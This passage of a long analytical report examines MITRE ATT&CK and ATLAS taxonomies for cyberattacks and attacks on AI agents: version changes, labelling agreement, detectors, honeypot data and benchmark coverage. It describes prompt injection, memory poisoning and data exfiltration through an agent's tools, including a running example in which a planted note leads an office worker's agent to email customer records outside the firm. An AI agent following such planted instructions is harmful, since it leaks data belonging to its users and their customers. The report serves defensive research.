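MITRE's replies deal well with the measurement problem, and security teams now have better tools than a heat map for finding weak detections. But the replies do little about the commercial problem, because vendors can still advertise a large number. The calculator can even produce a coverage report for executives, who may well read only the total. The fraction would at least be harder to inflate than the old percentage, because a vendor would have to write rules for many implementations, and weak rules would lower its quality scores. Buyers will benefit only if they ask for the fraction and for the rules or an independent test behind it.

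The sceptics' evidence also has a gap, because neither Virkud and colleagues, who studied rules, nor Shen and colleagues, who studied test results, compared coverage with what happened to customers afterwards. They show that a high coverage figure can mean very little, but not that pursuing one made anyone less safe than they would have been without a matrix. Virkud and colleagues object to one use of ATT&CK, but still call it "a fantastic knowledge base".

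Zenity's advice on measuring maturity shows that this use is already beginning for AI agents. The cells in ATLAS can be even broader than those in ATT&CK. A filter that recognises one stock phrase in a document could turn the cell for indirect prompt injection green, although an attacker can word the same instruction in more ways than anyone could list. MITRE's catalogue of implementations covers ATT&CK techniques, so a company that wanted to report a fraction for that cell would first have to decide what to use as the denominator.

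## Whether categories and labels stay consistent as attacks change

A company can compare this year's coverage with last year's, or its own incidents with a competitor's, only if the labels mean the same thing each time. But the people who maintain a taxonomy can change its categories. Researchers can give one attack several names, so that readers don't realise two papers describe the same thing. Two analysts using the same taxonomy can also label the same attack differently. Careful record-keeping by MITRE can fix much of the trouble caused by changing categories, but it won't make analysts choose the same labels.

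### How ATT&CK replaces its entries

MITRE has published a main ATT&CK release about twice a year since 2018. According to MITRE's *Version History*, a main release raises the first version number, as from 18 to 19, and small corrections raise the second. Each entry also has its own version number.

MITRE's release notes define three ways an entry can leave the catalogue. MITRE can revoke an entry, which means another entry replaces it and the data records which one. It can also deprecate an entry without replacing it, or delete it from the data altogether. Revocation is the easiest for users, because software can follow the record from the old entry to the new one. Deprecation leaves old labels with no new entry to map to, and it isn't always final. In October 2026 MITRE brought back a mobile technique, Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, that had last appeared in version 11,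 in 2022. Counts of mobile techniques over those four years would therefore lose this technique and later regain it, regardless of what attackers were doing.

Taxonomy drift is a change in categories or their meaning that stops labels from different dates matching. MITRE's move to sub-techniques in 2020 caused a lot of it. In a fictional campaign that MITRE's researchers labeled in 2017, encrypting the stolen documents came under Exfiltration. Since 2020, the same action has come under Archive Collected Data, which belongs to Collection. An analyst who charted exfiltration across that year would see a drop even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

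### The split of Defense Evasion

MITRE made the largest recent change in version 19, on 28 April 2026, when it split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Stealth covers hiding from defences that still work, for example by disguising a malicious file. Defense Impairment covers attacks on the defences themselves, such as switching off antivirus software.

Users had about six months' warning. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* describes a presentation at MITRE's October 2025 conference, when the planned name for the second tactic was still Impair Defenses. MITRE also had a decent reason for the change. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* says that a team should investigate suspected hiding, but should respond to a disabled security tool with immediate containment and a check on whether the tool can still be trusted. D3 sells software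 to the teams that have to make this change, but the point seems right.

The identifiers cause the trouble. Stealth kept Defense Evasion's old one, TA0005, and Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112. MITRE also retired the technique Impair Defenses (T1562) and gave its contents new identifiers.

| What the attacker does | Version 18 | Version 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Disables security tools | Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques | Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) |
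| Turns off logging in a cloud service | Sub-technique of T1562 | T1685.002 |
| Changes a computer's firewall | Sub-technique of T1562 | T1686 |
| Restarts a machine in safe mode, where security tools may not run | Sub-technique of T1562 | T1688 |
| Forces a system to use an older, weaker feature | Sub-technique of T1562 | T1689 |
| Stops a machine recording typed commands | Sub-technique of T1562 | T1690 |

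All the new entries belong to Defense Impairment. However, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that the tactic field of the revoked firewall entry and the other revoked sub-techniques changed from "defense-evasion" to "stealth". A script that reads the tactic from the old record without following the link to the replacement will count disabling a firewall as Stealth instead of Defense Impairment.

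Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* describes the work this created for its customers. Elastic relabels its own rules automatically, but customers have to relabel any they wrote themselves. For each rule that still has the old tactic, they must decide whether it detects hiding or sabotage, and a few techniques have moved to other tactics. Rules with a deprecated label don't appear on the coverage map, so the map can show less coverage even though the rules detect the same things as before.

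Past alerts are harder to deal with because each one stores a copy of its rule's labels from the day it fired. A search for TA0005 can therefore return Defense Evasion alerts from the spring and Stealth alerts from the autumn, without warning that they differ. Elastic suggests searching for TA0005 and TA0112 together, which roughly rebuilds the old category. But extending a chart of Stealth alone to dates before the change requires relabelling the old alerts.

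### What version-matching tools can do

MITRE published a crosswalk for the split, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has more general tools. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes two of them. ATT&CK Sync is a website that lists every change between any two versions of ATT&CK. Mappings Editor helps people who maintain a table linking ATT&CK to something else, such as a list of security controls. It flags each row whose ATT&CK entry has changed so that a person can review it.

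Such tools work well when one entry replaces another, which is the usual case, since most techniques in the old Defense Evasion tactic kept their identifiers. They can't reclassify old cases when an entry is split and the old label didn't record the difference. For instance, Exploitation for Defense Evasion covered attackers who exploit a software flaw either to hide or to break a security product. MITRE renamed it Exploitation for Stealth and added a separate technique for breaking security products, so someone has to reread each old case to see which technique applies.

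Open Security Architecture ran into a similar limit when it updated the Center's table linking ATT&CK techniques to the US government's standard security controls. It used MITRE's records of which techniques had replaced which to update the table from ATT&CK version 16.1 to version 20. Of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in version 20, 144 (20%) still have no entry, because those records don't show which controls apply to a technique that the original mappers never considered.

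### A study that came out five weeks after the split

A change in taxonomy can make figures out of date before they are published. In Anthropic's study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) labelled 832 banned accounts using ATT&CK version 18, which was current at the time. Version 19 had replaced it by the time they published on 3 June. They reported Defense Evasion as the largest tactic and Impair Defenses as the fourth most common technique, but neither category exists in version 19.

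A reader can restate some of the figures in version 19's terms and not others.

| Figure in the study | In version 19's terms |
|---|---|
| 64.7% of accounts used Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | Unchanged, now under Stealth |
| 30.3% used Process Injection (T1055) | Unchanged |
| 54.9% used Impair Defenses (T1562) | 54.9% used at least one of its replacements; the share for each is unknown |
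| 84.4% used Defense Evasion | Stealth: between 64.7% and 84.4%. Defense Impairment: between 54.9% and 84.4% |
| The median account used 16 techniques | Unknown, because merging and splitting entries changes the count |

The lower limits in the fourth row come from the techniques that each new tactic inherited. The upper limits assume that no account did anything that fits only the entries new in version 19, such as the Social Engineering technique under Stealth. Dividing up the 84.4% doesn't give the shares for the new tactics, because many accounts belong in both. At least 35% must have used both obfuscation and Impair Defenses, because 64.7 plus 54.9 is 35.2 more than 84.4.

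The ranking of tactics is now uncertain too. Guru and colleagues found Develop Capabilities, a technique under the tactic Resource Development, in 69% of accounts, so Resource Development appeared in at least that many. If Stealth's share is near the bottom of its range, Resource Development was more common than Stealth. Defense Evasion may have ranked first partly because MITRE had placed so many techniques under it.

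Anthropic could settle most of this with each account's list of techniques and MITRE's crosswalk. For the few entries that MITRE divided by purpose, someone would have to go back to the written summaries of what each account did. MITRE has done this kind of work on its own examples. *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), an entry MITRE created in April 2026, includes the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid among its examples. MITRE could relabel that case because it had a description of what the attackers did, which readers of a published percentage don't have.

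These sums are possible because Guru and colleagues stated which version they used. Other researchers kept using the old tactic, Defense Evasion, through the summer. *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (2026), from August, keeps the label for consistency, but a footnote explains the split and lists the three techniques affected. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang et al., 2026), also from August, reports that Defense Evasion attacks succeeded in 1,289 of 1,426 attempts, or 90.4%. One of its test cases switches off a machine's system log, which version 19 counts as Defense Impairment. The combined figure doesn't show whether attacks that hide activity succeeded as often as attacks that impair defenses.

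### Monthly releases in ATLAS

ATLAS changes much faster than ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues' year of data spanned three main versions of ATT&CK, so they labelled everything with the last of the three to avoid mixing versions. A year of incidents labelled with ATLAS could span a dozen releases. A company that labels each incident as it happens, with the version current at the time, will gradually find more kinds of attack just because the list has grown.

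Some entries have also changed meaning. The identifier for LLM Plugin Compromise now refers to AI Agent Tool Invocation, though an old report that uses it may concern a chatbot with one add-on. When MITRE divided up tool poisoning in July 2026, older labels remained correct but were less specific than the new ones. An analyst can update them only if the original report specifies which part of the tool was malicious.

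Monthly updating is probably worth it for defenders. Someone investigating a poisoned memory this month needs a label now, and waiting until October would mean forcing the case into an entry that doesn't fit. For people who study trends, the kind of change matters more than the pace. Adding an entry does little damage because the old labels stay valid, but reusing an identifier for something narrower does a great deal. The worst recent example of such reuse came from ATT&CK, which updates more slowly. MITRE could keep adding to ATLAS every month, save reorganisations for a yearly release, and issue a new identifier whenever a meaning changes. Keeping TA0005 in April spared users some broken rules, but those failures would have alerted them to the change.

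### One attack under 29 names

A shared list of identifiers is meant to stop people from giving the same attack different names. Without one, a single attack on language models can end up with many names. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract every attack mentioned in 932 papers from 2023 to 2026. It found 29 names across 376 papers for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for strings of characters that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Another jailbreaking method, AutoDAN, had 11 names across 259 papers.

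Some of the 29 are presumably trivial, such as an abbreviation and its full form, but the effect on counting is still large. Iyer and colleagues merged duplicates to reduce 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks, then tried to match these to their own 507-entry taxonomy. Only 2.1% had exactly the same name as an entry and another 2.7% had a similar one, so a language model had to match the other 95.2% by meaning. Name matches were rare partly because Iyer and colleagues gave their entries long descriptive names, but a simple text search still wouldn't have worked.

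Merging names can also combine techniques that are different. The team had to write more than 50 groups of variants by hand, with rules to keep GCG from being merged into a general term such as "gradient-based". Of the 76 suspicious or conflicting claims that an attack was new, five were rediscoveries that didn't credit the original, while 16 involved methods that looked like duplicates but were different. In the finished taxonomy, 60 entries each contain ten or more distinct techniques. The largest, for altered images that mislead a model, contains 126, and giving them all one identifier would hide their differences.

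The same attack on agents can already have several names. Poisoned memory has three, one each in ATLAS, Microsoft's taxonomy and OWASP's list. A crosswalk can link them, but that gets harder if every new paper adds its own.

### How often labellers agree

Even with one taxonomy and settled names, people may label the same attack differently. Iyer and colleagues had two experts independently classify 115 attacks using a taxonomy of 507 narrow entries. The team also sorted the entries into a grid of 24 cells by the attacker's target and the defence the attack gets around. The experts chose the same narrow entry for 70.4% of the attacks and the same cell for 86.1%.

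Two people labelling at random would sometimes agree, especially with few categories. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.84 for the cells and 0.70 for the narrow entries. The second figure is nearly the same as the raw agreement of 70.4% because, with 507 entries to choose from, almost no agreement is expected by chance.

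In 29 of the 34 disagreements, one expert accepted the label that the language model had proposed and the other wanted a more specific one from the same branch. But in 16 of the 34, the experts put the attack in different cells, and these cases clustered in a few areas. For attacks that extract private information, the experts disagreed about the cell in 6 of 15 cases. Discussion and a written rule for borderline cases raised agreement on cells to 89.6%. The experts' agreement is probably higher than it would have been if they had chosen labels without seeing the model's proposals.

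Language models do about as well on this task. The two experts checked a sample of 200 of the first model's labels and judged 92% correct. A second model labelled the same 200 attacks and agreed with the first on the target for 94.5% and on the cell for 80.5%. The experts' check was a more lenient test than the comparison between models, because it's easier to accept a reasonable label than to choose the same one independently.

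Labelling an intrusion with ATT&CK is harder. An analyst first has to decide how many separate actions a report describes, then choose one or more of 706 techniques and sub-techniques for each. Small disagreements add up over an attack with many steps, such as the six-step attack on the office worker's agent. If two analysts agreed on each step 86.1% of the time, independently of the other steps, they would agree on all six only 41% of the time. At 70.4% per step, that falls to 12%. The security products that Virkud and colleagues compared shared even fewer labels, though that comparison overstates the disagreement.

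An organisation that shares labels should expect the broad ones to stay more consistent than the narrow ones. It can measure the difference by having two people label the same sample of its reports. Guru and colleagues don't report doing this for their 13,873 observations.

### Whether a core of techniques lasts

Attackers on ordinary networks largely keep doing the same things, so drift in labels matters less there. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) analysed 1,214 records of techniques used by 44 attackers and other entities between 2017 and 2024. Defense Evasion accounted for 15–20% of the records every year. Guru and colleagues found little change in the most common techniques between the two halves of the year they studied, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves.

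The healthcare figures are weaker evidence than they look. A category as broad as Defense Evasion can keep the same share while the techniques within it shift from hiding to sabotage. The data also depend on what victims notice. According to the study, some other tactics may seem to decline because stealthier attacks leave fewer traces to report.

Evidence about individual behaviours is more convincing. MITRE's entry on disabling security tools lists more than a hundred groups, programs and campaigns, from the 2015 power grid attack to recent ransomware. The behaviour has lasted over a decade, even though its identifier changed in April. Picus' *The Red Report™ 2026* (2026), which draws on 1.1 million malicious files, ranked Impair Defenses eighth among all techniques shortly before MITRE retired that label. If Picus uses version 20 for its next edition, the technique will drop off the list,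 and a reader who didn't know about the split might think attackers had lost interest.

For agents, the evidence is mixed. In the papers Iyer and colleagues studied, the share of attack mentions presented as new fell from 26.9% in the second half of 2023 to 14.7% a year later. They describe the share as settling at around 18%, but it has risen in each half-year since that low point and reached 20.4% in the first half of 2026. It is also higher for prompt injection (31.4%), the category that matters most for agents, than for jailbreaking (21.9%). Over the same period, attacks that hijack a system or its tools grew from 5% to 16% of the distinct attacks.

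Researchers get published for finding something new, though, so their papers make a field look less settled than attackers' habits would. ATT&CK also keeps gaining entries, and it still has a core. Whether old methods stay in use is a better test of stability than whether new ones appear. Indirect prompt injection has been in the literature since 2023, and Microsoft's testers still found it the most reliable way into deployed agents, often combined with memory poisoning. Those two techniques and theft through the agent's own tools form a plausible core, and all three appear in the running example.

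The core of agent taxonomies still consists of researchers' methods. As of July 2026, MITRE had not rated indirect prompt injection or memory poisoning as used by real attackers, and the oldest examples are only about three years old. If these techniques appear in incident reports for several more years, agent taxonomies will have the kind of foundation that ATT&CK has. Until then, anyone who labels an attack on an agent should record the taxonomy version with the label, because MITRE may well reorganise the category.

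## Whether a shared taxonomy improves the defence of agents

Supporters of shared taxonomies usually assume that labels help stop attacks in three steps. First, someone develops a detection or mitigation for each named technique. Defenders then count how often attackers use each technique and deal with the common ones first. Finally, attackers have to change how they work, which takes more effort than changing a file or an address. Each step is plausible for ordinary networks, but agents leave different records, and attackers who target them can change different things.

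New mitigations have at least accompanied the naming of techniques. Cunningham and Dotter report that the Secure AI project added more than ten mitigations to ATLAS. The project also began writing playbooks for rehearsing attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. Detections are harder to produce because they need a record in which the attack looks different from ordinary work.

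### What an agent's records show

The table below lists records that a company could keep about an agent, with the ATLAS labels each might support.

| Record | Possible ATLAS labels | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text the agent read, and its source | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Whether the agent acted on it |
| Tool calls | AI Agent Tool Invocation; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Whether the user wanted the action |
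| Writes to memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Whether the stored text came from the user or a stranger |
| Changes to settings | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Whether someone approved the change |
| The agent's permissions | None | Whether anyone misused them |

A defender cannot assign most of these labels from a single record. In the attack on the office worker's agent, the log of tool calls shows that the agent emailed customer records to an outside address. The defender also needs the memory log and the source of the original document to see that a stranger asked for the email.

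Joining records also makes labelling more accurate. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to label activity on a Linux machine with ATT&CK techniques. The models did worst with raw logs, which were often too long for them to read, so the system first condenses the logs into a graph of what the attacker did. It handles one technique at a time and does not yet cover attacks with several stages.

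*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews methods that watch for unexpected sequences of tool calls or unusual use of computing resources. These methods tend to work better than filters that only inspect prompts, though multi-step attacks can still evade them. Researchers have done less work on detecting anomalies in memory, where an attacker's instructions can remain between sessions.

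### Telling a poisoned memory from an ordinary note

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an operating system can protect the files that hold an agent's memory, instructions and settings. The researchers mapped attacks on these files to ATLAS and ATT&CK entries and ran 55 of these attacks. In 35, planted text led the model to change its own files. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the harmful file operation directly, as a compromised agent might. For comparison, they used 60 ordinary runs, 32 of which changed such files for legitimate reasons.

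They tried nine detectors, including these four:

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks caught | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Activity that matches preset rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| CART, a decision tree | Unusual writes, judged by features such as size and timing | 15 of the 23 it could assess | 3 of 60 |

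AIDE flagged every ordinary run that changed a file and none of the others, so it was detecting file changes rather than poisoning. At these rates, if one session in a thousand contained an attack, AIDE would raise about 560 false alarms for each real one. The decision tree would raise about 180 and miss nearly three quarters of the attacks.

Better logging wouldn't have solved this. Chen and colleagues compared the agent's activity in 21 of the attacks with a clean run of the same task. The system could identify the changed file and the program that changed it in every attack and clean run. Where the planted text came from a file, they could usually also trace the path from reading it to writing the memory, but the clean runs had the same path because the agent's normal work includes reading documents and making notes on them.

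These detectors received data about file operations, but not the content of the notes or the user's request. A detector that also had that information might do much better, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one. They also used a lightweight agent on Linux, so the rates may not apply to other agents or operating systems.

Some mitigations worked better. Three access controls blocked all six tested ways of altering the memory file, but they also blocked approved updates. Backups that the agent couldn't reach restored its files after all eight attacks tested, provided someone knew which backup to use. Chen and colleagues suggest treating changes to memory as a separate security decision, for example by sending them through a trusted program. The firm in the running example could do this without being able to recognise a prompt injection. So having a name for memory poisoning seems more likely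 to lead to a useful mitigation than to a reliable way of detecting it.

### How often attackers use each technique

Defenders who want to start with the most common techniques need counts from real attacks. A honeypot, a decoy server with no legitimate users, can provide them. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built one that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines. They put two versions, one more responsive than the other, each on both a commercial cloud service and a university network. The four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses over 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026.

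| What the visitor tried to do | Interactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which software or models the server had | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Send a prompt or other input to a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

More than half of the prompts were simple sums, probably to check that a model was answering. But some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency mining software, steal login credentials or make a model ask its users for bitcoin. Others offered the model tools for tasks such as reading files, apparently hoping to use it as an agent.

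Elzer and colleagues matched this activity to 14 of ATLAS's 16 tactics. The other two, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement, were hardly possible on a decoy with nothing behind it. One attempt is enough to put a tactic on the list, so a defender who saw only the list might think attackers were active across almost the whole matrix, when four fifths of the traffic consisted of requests to find out what the server had.

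Even a ranking based on counts depends on what one counts. The server's front page ranked eighth by requests but first by visiting addresses. A single address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy, 22% of the total for all four. One decoy also received 3,593 of the 3,832 attempts to download models. A company that ran only one of the four decoys would have reached a different view of how common such attempts are.

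The honeypot recorded no indirect prompt injection, but its decoys didn't read documents or web pages for anyone, so it was a poor place to look. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of such injections. After validating the matches, they had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections, while comments and other user posts accounted for 1.8%. Cases from two other sources brought the total to 15,387. Roughly 4,000 of these were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to identify bots.

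The injections rarely worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. When the text kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google also searched the web for prompt injections, and many of the matches were research papers and articles about the subject. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, the real injections seemed to be mostly experiments or pranks by individual site authors. An outsider who wanted one firm's customer records would have little reason to post the instructions on a public page, so neither search can show how common that attack is. Defenders of agents don't yet have a reliable frequency ranking.

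### Common techniques and dangerous attackers

Even a reliable ranking would help only if the most common techniques were also the most important. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, with 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and sub-techniques. The attackers used Anthropic's model, Claude, to attack other people's computers rather than agents, so the frequencies can't be used to predict what an agent will face.

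Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100 by adding three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35)** covers how far the model could enable the harm, and whether the person used it through an interface that makes automation easy.
- **Impact (up to 30)** covers actual or potential consequences.

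Security teams traditionally multiply these factors, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them together instead because they wanted to notice, for example, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. As a result, the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (*r* = 0.27), accounting for roughly 7% of the variation. The riskiest attacker, an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, scored 100 with 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. GTG-1002 stood out because it had built software that let Claude choose and carry out one step after another, from scanning networks to moving between machines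 with stolen credentials. People set the direction and controlled the final download of data.

Frequency was a poor guide to risk too. The most widespread tactics, such as hiding from defences, were about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk accounts. Lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network, made up only 0.7% of observations, yet the 54 accounts that used it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. A defender who addressed tactics in order of frequency would reach lateral movement very late.

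These results depend on Anthropic's own risk score, parts of which came from Anthropic's classifiers and Claude. Guru and colleagues also say that lateral movement is among the activities their scoring weights most heavily, so its link with high scores may partly result from that weighting. The comparison between GTG-1002 and the medium-risk accounts is more convincing, because investigators knew what the group had done.

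For agents too, the order and combination of techniques can matter more than their number, as when a stranger's note leads the office worker's agent to send an email. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories to ATT&CK for AI systems that link techniques together and make decisions on their own, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. Such categories would make similar cases easier to find, but they wouldn't record which step led to which.

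### Recording the sequence with Attack Flow

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a format for recording sequences, called Attack Flow. The Center's *Archived Projects* explains that defenders often track one action at a time, which makes it harder to understand an attack and defend against it. A flow is a diagram that connects actions with the conditions they depend on, and operators show how branches combine. This is how the attack on the office worker's agent might look, with possible defences added:

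| Part of the flow | What happens | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent reads the document and follows its instructions | Treat outside documents as untrusted |
| Action | It saves the instructions to memory | Ask the worker to approve the note |
| Condition | A later session loads the note, and the agent can still read customer records and send email | Check where the note came from, or remove one of the permissions |
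| Action | It collects customer records | Limit how many it can read |
| Action | It emails them to the outsider | Hold messages to unfamiliar recipients |

ATLAS has no clear label for the step in the third row. Analysts can record that step in a flow as a condition, which doesn't need a technique label, so they can describe what happened even if they disagree about the label. The row also shows that the theft depends on two permissions that are each harmless enough alone.

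An attack flow can help a team choose where to defend. MITRE Engenuity's *Purple Teaming with Attack Flow* recommends defending the start of the flow and its chokepoints rather than trying to build defences for every technique. For agents, the chokepoints look more promising than the start, because Microsoft's testers found injection through outside content the most reliable way in. The instructions can arrive in an email, a web page or a shared file, but this attack still has to pass through the agent's memory and its email tool.

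Attack Flow version 4, announced in July (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026, *Attack Flow*), supports ATLAS as well as ATT&CK. Users can mark which steps they detected and which they have fixed, and the software suggests mitigations and detection strategies from ATT&CK. Those suggestions will probably be sparse for an attack like this one, since most of ATLAS's agent entries have no link to ATT&CK.

The new version can also draft a flow from a written report and suggest ATT&CK techniques that often occur alongside those already in it. This saves time but makes it easier to break ATT&CK's rule against assuming techniques that a report doesn't mention. Cunningham and Robbins tell teams to check the draft against the report. They give no figures on whether teams that use flows stop more attacks.

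### What attackers would have to change

The last step in the supporters' argument comes from Bianco's Pyramid of Pain. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) gives rough times for attackers to make changes at the pyramid's levels: under an hour to replace a file hash, weeks to replace a tool and months to change a way of working. The times don't always follow the pyramid's order. Bianco ranks domain names as harder to change than network addresses, but the paper gives minutes for domain names and a day or two for network addresses.

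The exact words of an injection belong at the bottom with the file hash. An attacker can reword a sentence in seconds, or have a language model do it. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a system that develops injections automatically for about $20 in fees, plus a subscription that covered its most expensive model. Anyone who can pay that can replace a blocked phrase many times.

When an attacker rewords an instruction, the model may no longer follow it, whereas a recompiled program usually still does the same thing. The attacker therefore has to test the new wording, preferably on the same kind of agent. A company can make this testing harder by detecting repeated failed attempts, but not if the attacker can practise on a copy of the agent elsewhere.

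McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, argues that labels should follow the attacker's intent, such as using a particular tool or causing a particular effect, because many wordings lead to the same action. Damianakis and Psounis found that most of ATLAS's agent entries already describe how an attack arrives or what it is for, so those entries still apply after the attacker rewords the text.

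The labelled behaviour can still be easy to change. If the company blocks email to strangers, the outsider can try to get the records out through a web request, a public code-sharing page or a link for the worker to click, all of which McHugh lists. In EchoLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the data could leave through one of Microsoft's own servers, which was on the list of approved destinations. Switching routes is easy while the agent has several, and gets harder as the company closes them.

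How hard an attack is depends heavily on the agent's permissions. Bianco's argument about how hard it is for attackers to retrain is less certain with AI, because a model can now supply some of the skill an attacker lacks. In Anthropic's data, technical skill correlated only weakly (*r* = 0.28) with the other parts of the risk score. But an outsider with excellent skills or an excellent model still can't use an email tool that the agent doesn't have. The behaviour most worth detecting is therefore what the attack requires, in this case reading customer records and sending them out of the firm.

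There is little evidence on how attackers respond when defenders of agents block them. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected, perhaps because the people writing them have not needed to vary the wording. But the study found injections by searching for typical phrases, so it would have missed many whose wording had already been changed.

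### Whether fewer attacks succeed

No study discussed here shows that using a taxonomy reduced the number of successful attacks, on agents or on ordinary networks. The closest result comes from work by Giarrusso and colleagues, cited by McHugh, in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model, detected 65.9% of jailbreaks without a taxonomy in its instructions and 78.0% with one. This useful improvement suggests that categories can help a model recognise attacks, but recognising jailbreaks in a test is different from stopping an attacker who can see that an attempt failed and try again.

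Anthropic used its findings to update the systems that detect misuse of Claude, but Guru and colleagues don't report how many attacks those systems stopped before and after the change. Chen and colleagues measured defences against attacks they chose partly by using ATLAS and ATT&CK. Their detectors and backups didn't use the labels, and a protected backup would restore a poisoned memory just as well if the technique had no name. The taxonomies may have helped them decide what to protect, but they didn't compare their choices with those of a team working without one.

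## Whether a shared taxonomy widens the coverage of security evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing systems. Its score reflects only the attacks its designers included, and its results don't show what they left out. A tester can look for gaps by sorting the tests into a taxonomy drawn up by someone other than the benchmark's designers and seeing which categories have none. Iyer and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks did this in May 2026 with the 507-entry taxonomy they had built from 2,521 distinct attacks in 932 papers.

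### The Palo Alto Networks audit

For the audit, Iyer and colleagues used their 24-cell grid, which has a row for each of four attacker goals and a column for each of six defences an attack might bypass. The rows come from STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of software threat. The team dropped spoofing and repudiation as not applicable to attacks on a running model. The numbers below are taxonomy entries, and the letters mark the cells that three benchmarks test (H for HarmBench, I for InjecAgent, A for AgentDojo).

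| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

An attack is a safety bypass if it succeeds once the model writes something harmful, and hijacking if it succeeds only when the model takes an action, such as calling a tool. Among the columns, instructional attacks override the model's earlier instructions, persuasive ones get around its safety training, and obfuscated ones disguise a request so that input filters miss it. Cross-modal attacks use images or sound. Attacks on model internals interfere with how the model generates text or extract information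 about how it works.

All three benchmarks date from 2024. HarmBench tests whether 18 attack methods can make a model comply with 510 kinds of harmful request. InjecAgent tests agents against indirect prompt injection, combining 17 ordinary user tasks with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Of the 62 instructions, 30 cause direct harm and 32 steal data. AgentDojo gives agents 97 everyday tasks involving office work, Slack, travel and banking, and hides instructions in tool outputs to make 629 security cases.

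The team placed the benchmarks by hand, listing each attack method a benchmark used, matching it to a taxonomy entry and looking up that entry's cell. A cell counted as fully covered if the benchmark had at least five methods or a dedicated set of tests for it, and as partly covered if it had fewer. The agent benchmarks' attacks didn't match single entries, so the team placed them by goal and means of delivery.

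HarmBench covers four cells, all in the top row, and the two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover the same two cells in the indirect injection column. Together the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. Iyer and colleagues say the three have no cells in common, but that is true only of HarmBench compared with the agent benchmarks. Three more benchmarks for chat models (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) added no new cells.

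None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption, in which the attacker makes a system slow, expensive or useless. Published attacks of this kind work well. OverThink, for example, made models generate up to 46 times as much text while reasoning, and their answers were still correct. A benchmark that checks only the answers would count that as a success for the model. To detect such attacks, testers would have to measure cost and response time, which none of the six does.

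This is the best argument for measuring evaluations against a taxonomy, because designers can see from the empty row what to measure as well as what to attack. Iyer and colleagues then drafted a specification for one of the empty cells, with 13 entries, published evidence and a list of measurements. They didn't build the benchmark, so their example shows how a taxonomy could widen testing, but not that one has.

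### Three answers to the same question

The audit's headline figure is 25%, or 6 of 24 cells. The same table supports very different figures.

| What is counted | Covered | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with any coverage | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| Cells with full coverage | 4 | 24 | 17% |
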